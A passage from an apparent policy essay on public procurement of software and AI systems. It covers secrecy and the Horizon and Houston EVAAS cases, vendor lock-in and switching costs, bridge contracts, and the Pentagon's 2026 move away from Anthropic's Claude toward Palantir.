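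Horizon's main purpose at first was to replace paper benefit payments with a card. After repeated delays, the card was dropped in May 1999, and the project became mainly a way to automate post offices. The National Audit Office's *The Cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card Project* records charges of £571 million in the Post Office's accounts and £180 million in ICL's. In July 1999, the Post Office signed the agreement under which Fujitsu still runs Horizon, apparently without inviting other companies to bid for the changed project.

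### The error logs

Because Fujitsu ran the system, it held the best evidence of what was wrong with it, including a log of known errors and records of the faults its engineers investigated. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster accused of theft therefore needed evidence that was mostly in Fujitsu's records.

Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a bug that had caused discrepancies in the accounts of about 60 branches. Their meeting notes included a warning that the bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. No one told Misra's lawyers about the bug, and she went to prison while pregnant.

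The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu let it request a fixed number of detailed transaction records each year, and further requests cost extra. This gave investigators a financial reason not to ask for data that might have cleared someone.

When 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office, its lawyers initially disputed that the error log was relevant and argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually obtained the log and thousands of related records. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Bugs could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. According to Stotles' timeline, the accounting firm Deloitte had told the Post Office about remote changes in a 2014 review.

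In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

By mid-November 2026, the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system had published only one of its six volumes. That volume, from July 2025, covers compensation and the suffering the scandal caused. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reported that the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The other volumes will cover Horizon's history from its beginning and include the inquiry's main findings on who withheld the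 evidence and why. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that he was still months from finishing because the people he planned to criticize had a right to respond first.

### Horizon's uncompeted extensions

On April 30, 2021, a week after the Court of Appeal's ruling, the Post Office signed a £42.5 million extension with Fujitsu. The Post Office's public notice, *IT services* (2021), lists one tender and gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the reason for not holding a competition. The Post Office argued that a new supplier would struggle with such an old and complex system, and that switching would put reliability at risk.

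More one-year extensions followed. The latest runs from April 2026 to March 2027 and costs £41 million, according to the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). That extension brought the contract's total value to £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original £846.7 million. The Post Office warned that it might need Fujitsu for another six to 12 months after that. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Post Office had still not signed a contract for replacement software.

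The public could read the price and the reasons for the choice in the notices. The Post Office also answered a UK freedom of information request about the latest extension with the £41 million figure and a link to the notice. But neither the 2021 notice nor the 2025 one mentions false shortfalls or whether Fujitsu had fixed their causes, and it took a lawsuit to obtain the error logs.

The 2021 extension improved access in one respect by adding a process for the Post Office to use some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, so that it could modernize Horizon and eventually leave. Fujitsu accepted this without facing a rival bidder, but only 22 years after the two signed their agreement.

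### The Houston teachers' scores

The school district in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) could not see how the software it used to rate teachers worked. The program, EVAAS, from the software company SAS, compared students' test scores with the scores it predicted from their earlier results and attributed part of the difference to the teacher. A low rating could contribute to a teacher losing their job. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and did not give them to the teachers or the district.

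The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled that their main claim could go to trial. The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's property, and a public employee can have a property interest in a job protected by a contract. Courts that cover Texas require a school district that dismisses such a teacher to explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any errors in them.

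The Houston school district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. A programming mistake or data-entry error could make a score wrong, and the teacher would have no way to know. The district would not promptly fix even a known mistake, because correcting one score could require a new analysis of the whole system and change other teachers' scores.

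Smith compared this to an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. The tests might have been accurate, but the controllers had no chance to check them.

The district argued that SAS was entitled to keep its secrets. Smith agreed, but said this didn't entitle the district to use those secrets against its employees. If a secret algorithm prevented a fair procedure, the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." He rejected the teachers' broader argument that using EVAAS was so irrational that it violated the Constitution. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, so the case never went to trial.

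Smith did not discuss whether Houston had invited other companies to bid, and it is unclear how the district chose SAS. His reasoning would apply either way, because competitive bidding would not make a secret formula any easier for a teacher to check.

### Where the secrecy came from

Lack of competition is the weakest explanation for the secrecy in these cases. Three bidders competed for the Horizon contract. The Post Office was responsible for the most harmful nondisclosure, since as the prosecutor it had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defense. It had access to some of that evidence and could have pressed Fujitsu for more. Under a better contract, the Post Office would have had free requests and a clear right to the error log, but it might still have failed to ask, or withheld what it found.

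Competition could have had an indirect effect, because an organization that can't easily replace its supplier has a reason to avoid discovering that the system is unreliable. This may have been true of the Post Office, although the inquiry's unpublished volumes should provide better evidence of its motives. The contract extensions awarded without competition from 2021 onward can't have caused its prosecutions, which had ended years earlier.

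In Houston, trade secrets were the immediate obstacle. But the district had accepted a product whose scores it couldn't check, then used them to make decisions about people's jobs. Before signing, it could have demanded a way for teachers to verify their scores, or decided to use the scores only for training. A competition might have helped if the district had made openness a condition. Colorado, for example, measured students' growth with a different method whose code anyone could download. Without that condition, the district could still have chosen SAS.

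Sometimes an agency fails to ask for the data rights it will need. Officials in charge of FEMA's tool for assessing disaster damage told GAO that they couldn't share its outputs with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the necessary rights at the start. A state official planning repairs might therefore be unable to see FEMA's assessment of a damaged town.

Horizon and Houston show that an agency can hold a competition and still keep vital evidence from the people it accuses, and that a supplier's secrecy does most harm when the agency has agreed to it. But both cases are famous because they went badly, and neither is a clear example of a sole-source purchase of AI, so they can't show how often uncompeted contracts lead to secrecy.

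### The case for confidentiality

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some information private. A company may spend years developing a method that a rival could copy from a few pages of documentation. Publishing a fraud detector's rules could help people evade it, and training data may contain medical records or material that the supplier has no right to share. GAO has found that concerns about intellectual property rights discourage some companies from working with the Defense Department, and heavy disclosure rules could discourage more.

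Disclosing evidence of how a system behaves often exposes much less of a vendor's confidential information than disclosing its code. Misra's lawyers needed to know about errors in the Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu could have disclosed without publishing the program. Publishing a modern language model's code and the billions of numbers it consists of would rarely tell a benefits claimant why the model recommended a refusal. Test results and a record of the case would usually help more. The Houston teachers' case was harder, because the formula produced their scores directly and nobody could check the arithmetic without it.

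### Inspection without publication

An agency can let outsiders inspect a system without making it public. Federal employees face criminal penalties for improperly revealing a company's trade secrets, so an inspector general's staff can examine code without giving it to competitors. Similarly, GAO lets outside lawyers in bid protests read a rival company's proposal under a protective order, but they can't show it to their own client.

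Courts have also ordered this kind of access to software. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court let experts for a murder defendant examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, under a protective order. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered an inspection on stricter terms that the defense thought would prevent a proper review.

If the benefits agency hires a testing company to inspect its tool, the supplier shouldn't be able to choose the testers or block their conclusions. A nondisclosure agreement could prohibit the testers from publishing code but let them report, for example, that the tool wrongly refuses 6% of valid claims, and 15% of those from people with rare conditions. OMB's purchasing memo doesn't guarantee the right to publish such results, so the agency has to negotiate for it.

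A claimant needs more specific information than an overall error rate. The agency could provide the information the tool used, the version that was running, the reason for its recommendation and any known error that might have affected the case. If the tool misread the year on a scanned medical report and recorded an illness as beginning after the deadline, the claimant could spot the mistake without seeing any code. The tool would have to record these details when it made the recommendation, so the agency should require this in the supplier's contract.

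If a supplier won't allow even confidential inspection, the agency can still follow Smith's approach and let the supplier keep its secret. For example, it could use the tool to sort incoming mail but not to decide who gets benefits.

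## Whether the government can leave its supplier

An agency that stops using a secret tool to decide claims needs another tool or enough caseworkers to decide them by hand. If it has neither, it will probably keep the secret tool despite its faults.

Vendor lock-in can follow any award, because even the winner of an open competition ends up holding the agency's data and shaping how its staff work. A sole-source award makes lock-in more likely because there is no losing bidder who has studied the job and is ready to take over, and the agency can later cite the supplier's head start as a reason not to invite bids.

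### How one award leads to the next

Suppose the benefits agency buys its claims tool from one company for three years. The company stores every claim in its own format, with its own codes for illnesses and reasons for refusal. A rival would have to convert hundreds of thousands of records before it could start, and conversion errors could cause claims to be wrongly refused.

The agency may not have the right to give a rival those records. Some officials who ran the more established AI projects told GAO that the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms. This makes sense for the benefits agency, because a rival can write its own algorithm but can't recreate years of claims records.

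Officials running the Maven program found it hard to work out which data rights they would need to keep later purchases competitive. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting officers to discuss data rights, but still wanted more training afterward. They have since written more specific data terms into follow-on contracts.

Staff experience and security approvals make it harder to change suppliers. Caseworkers would have to learn the shortcuts and typical mistakes of a rival's tool, and officials would have to authorize it to handle sensitive medical records.

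By the third year, the existing supplier may be the only one who knows how the tool and the agency's records fit together. The agency can cite that knowledge to justify a follow-on award, as the Army Corps of Engineers did for its hurricane software. The agency may be right that nobody else could take over quickly, but that may be only because it failed to secure its data three years earlier.

In the justification, the agency could commit to converting its records to an open format as one of its plans for removing barriers to competition. OMB's purchasing memo requires newer AI contracts to address portability, but an agency with an older contract may have to buy those terms from the company it wants to leave.

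### When leaving pays

Suppose the incumbent charges $10 million a year and a rival offers an equally good tool for $7 million. Moving the records, retraining caseworkers and getting the new tool approved would cost $12 million. Over three years, the agency would save $9 million in fees, which is $3 million less than the cost of switching, so it stays with the incumbent.

Now suppose the original contract required the incumbent to return the records in a usable format and help with the transfer, and this cut the cost of moving to $5 million. The agency saves $3 million a year, so it recovers that cost in 20 months and is $4 million ahead after three years.

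Leaving pays if the yearly saving, multiplied by the number of years the agency plans ahead, exceeds the switching cost. The incumbent can therefore charge as much as the rival's price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years:

| Switching cost | Agency plans one year ahead | Agency plans three years ahead | Agency plans five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $19 million a year | $11 million a year | $9.4 million a year |
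| $5 million | $12 million a year | $8.7 million a year | $8 million a year |

With a $12 million switching cost and a three-year plan, the incumbent could raise its price from $10 million to almost $11 million and still keep the contract. It would have to cut its price below about $8.7 million to keep it if the contract had portability terms.

The one-year column shows the danger of short renewals. An agency that decides one year at a time compares a $3 million saving with a $12 million moving cost each time, so it always stays. After ten years it has paid the incumbent $100 million. If it had left at the start, it would have paid $82 million, including the move.

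This example assumes that the agency knows what leaving would cost, but the incumbent probably knows much more about that. The agency could find out by exporting a thousand claims and paying a rival to load them into the rival's system. It should also allow for the chance that the move goes badly, or that the rival raises its price once it becomes the incumbent.

### Bridge contracts

Agencies often use bridge contracts to keep an incumbent for short periods. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO has found agencies awarding successive bridge contracts that together lasted several years. In many cases, the agency could have foreseen or prevented the delay that made a bridge necessary. GAO blamed poor planning and purchasing staffs that were too small or inexperienced.

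No one knows how common bridge contracts are. Neither statute nor the FAR defines them, so the Congressional Research Service could not systematically identify them in federal contract data. GAO found that agencies also lacked the data to manage their use of these contracts.

The disputed award at the Labor Department's training center in Kentucky was a six-month bridge contract that could be extended for another six. The department had been trying for several years to award a new long-term contract, but successful bid protests and its own corrections kept delaying it. The protests, which are meant to protect competition, helped keep the incumbent in place.

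HHS's planned award to Anthropic would also serve as a bridge. An agency trying to avoid a gap in service has little time to negotiate, so it may extend a contract that lacks testing or exit rights.

Congress could define bridge contracts, cap their length or limit when agencies may use them. The Congressional Research Service warns that such restrictions could disrupt services. Congress could also require agencies to report their bridge contracts. Reporting would be less likely to disrupt services and would show which agencies keep extending the same contract.

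### What a safety demand is worth

Suppose the benefits agency wants the incumbent to retest the tool after every update. The tests are worth $2 million to the agency over three years, and the rival would include them in its price. If switching costs $12 million, the agency would be $1 million worse off by leaving, even counting the value of the tests. An incumbent that knows this can refuse without losing the contract, or charge extra for the tests.

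If switching costs $5 million, the agency would be $6 million better off leaving, including the value of the tests. The incumbent would have to offer price cuts and safeguards worth about that much to keep the contract, and could start by agreeing to the tests.

A locked-in agency can still leave if the problem is bad enough. If it expected the tool's errors to cost it $5 million in appeals and back payments over three years, and expected the rival's tool to avoid them, switching would save money even at the higher switching cost. The agency has the least power over moderate faults, which may harm many people without costing the agency enough to justify a move.

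The threat to leave also has to work quickly, because a rival that needs nine months to take over can't help an agency that discovers a dangerous error today. The agency may benefit more from being able to pause the tool and have caseworkers decide claims by hand. Oracle accepted tougher terms after the VA halted most launches of Oracle's electronic health record system, even though the VA had no replacement supplier ready.

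### Two tools that agencies dropped

The VA could easily drop the single company that had built its suicide-risk tool. The tool had never gone into regular use, and the VA still had its existing tools, so it had almost nothing to switch.

FEMA was in a weaker position with its damage-assessment tool because it was already using the tool and hadn't secured the right to share the results. Officials told GAO that sharing such data would be key to disaster recovery as AI takes on a larger role. If the restriction also covered sharing with other companies, FEMA couldn't have shown them its past assessments and asked whether they could do better.

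GAO doesn't link the missing rights to FEMA's decision to keep the supplier for another year. FEMA later retired the tool, so the missing rights didn't lock it in permanently.

An agency can leave a supplier most easily during a trial, while its old system is still running. An agency making a sole-source award could keep its old system in use for the first six months and set a date to decide whether to continue with the new one. It would pay for both systems during that time, but it could reject the new one without interrupting its work.

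### The Pentagon's forced exit from Claude

The Defense Department had four agreements with AI companies but still depended on Anthropic, so it had fewer alternatives than the agreements suggested. According to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, couldn't simply turn on a few other models because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

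Michael became alarmed after the military's January 2026 raid in Venezuela. Anthropic had asked Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to its access to Claude. Michael worried that the software might fail or refuse a request during a future operation. He told the *All-In* podcast that this was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders (Fortune, 2026).

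The dispute escalated over Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, a senior official told reporters that the department would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut ties (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). On March 6, just after the department declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical but allowed them up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

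Palantir had the hardest known part of replacing Claude. Its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude. A source told reporters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software (Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026)). A prompt written for one model may not work the same way with another, so Palantir would need to retest each workflow as well as reconnect it. For example, the new model might leave out a warning that an image is too blurry to identify a vehicle.

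The technology news site DIGIT reported that some Pentagon workers also resisted the change because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and that one expected replacing it to take months.

The 180 days ended on September 2. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent). On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

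So the department could leave, but it took about seven months. It also had advantages that the benefits agency would lack, including agreements with other leading AI companies and a contractor that could rebuild the software. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe the move as a success, and the department doesn't appear to have published what the move cost or a comparison of errors before and after.

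By May, the department had made deals with eight AI developers. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told reporters that defense officials were asking cloud companies to make their services work together so the department could switch models more easily. Oracle sells such services, but the request addresses the problem Michael described. A backup model is much more useful if the department has already connected it to classified systems.

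### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government could not label the company a supply-chain risk, order every agency to drop it, or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim."

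The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached a different result in a separate case. On September 25, it ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

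Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The courts disagreed about how far the government could go beyond ending its own purchases. An agency that only wants a safer tool shouldn't need to declare its supplier a security risk, but it does need a contract it can end and a replacement that works.

### Palantir's growing role

The Pentagon may have become more dependent on Palantir by moving away from Claude. Sankar said that users building AI applications on Palantir's software can choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others. This makes it easier to replace a model, but not necessarily the software that connects the models to military data. In March 2026, weeks after the break with Anthropic, the department reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military (Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI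 system* (2026)).

The Army had already signed a ten-year agreement with Palantir in July 2025 that combined many of the company's existing contracts and lets the Army spend up to $10 billion. When an umbrella contract includes several suppliers, an agency generally has to give each a fair chance at an order. Palantir is the only supplier in this agreement, so every order is sole-source. No public list appears to show what the Army has ordered so far or whether it considered alternatives first.

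Combining contracts could help the Army if it used its greater bargaining power to get one good set of data rights and exit rights. But combining them could also make leaving harder, because many offices would have to replace their software at about the same time. Outsiders can't easily tell which is more likely, because much of the information about Palantir's military work and pricing is reportedly classified.

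Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments since 2024, about half of it without competition, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. The share for federal contracts as a whole is 35%, although the two figures come from different sources and may count competition differently.

### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir". He directed two senior officials to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir's services through March 31, 2027, or about $1 million a day. He also told them to work with the military departments on funding options through the end of 2028, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* reports.

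Feinberg did not identify the products, the contracts the department would use or the source of the money. He also gave no legal ground for skipping competition. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, noted that the memo did not mention the written justification the law requires. But he acknowledged that the memo could be read as a request for ideas, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*.

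Feinberg did not necessarily break any rule by leaving out the justification, because a directive to find money is not a contract. The department would normally need a justification for a new sole-source contract, but perhaps not for orders under an existing agreement such as the Army's. If the department places such orders, the public might never learn why it considered only Palantir.

A defense official called the memo a "planning directive" and said such directives were standard practice. The official connected it to Business Operators for National Defense, a program that brings private-sector executives into military purchasing to speed up production. The official also said the department issues similar memos about many companies, but declined to name any. Publishing a few of them would make this explanation easier to check.

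### Whether the software earns its place

Palantir may keep winning work because its software is useful. Feinberg wrote that the software had helped the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions, and that this had already led to improvements. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If each of the 50 worked 80 hours, labor would have fallen a thousandfold.

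These claims come from a customer and a company that want to do more business with each other. Sankar's figures also measure speed, not how often the plans contain mistakes. Palantir's sales are better evidence of demand. The company reported revenue of about $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $809 million from the US government. More than half therefore came from other customers, many of which presumably could have bought something else.

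The better the software works, the more offices will build their work around it, and the more it will cost to leave. The department could keep using Palantir while testing whether it can export its data and run a few important workflows on another system. If the export fails, the department will find out before it needs to leave in a hurry.

### Palantir's complaint about being shut out

Palantir has also objected when another part of the Pentagon wouldn't let it compete. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing MARS, a system to replace its Cold War-era database of foreign military intelligence. Palantir filed a protest arguing that the agency was wasting money by building its own system and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial one, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

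The agency replied that MARS mostly uses commercial software in an open, modular system. This design can make it easier to replace one component without replacing the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole system works well or justify eight years of development. Palantir claimed that the results had been unreliable.

GAO dismissed the protest, and its docket for *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026) gives no reason. GAO can dismiss a case for procedural reasons or because an agency has agreed to reconsider, so the dismissal doesn't show that the Defense Intelligence Agency was right. A senior White House national security official told Axios that the government might cancel MARS and rethink the program. If Palantir replaced MARS, the agency could get a working system sooner, but it would need to secure its data and exit rights before signing.
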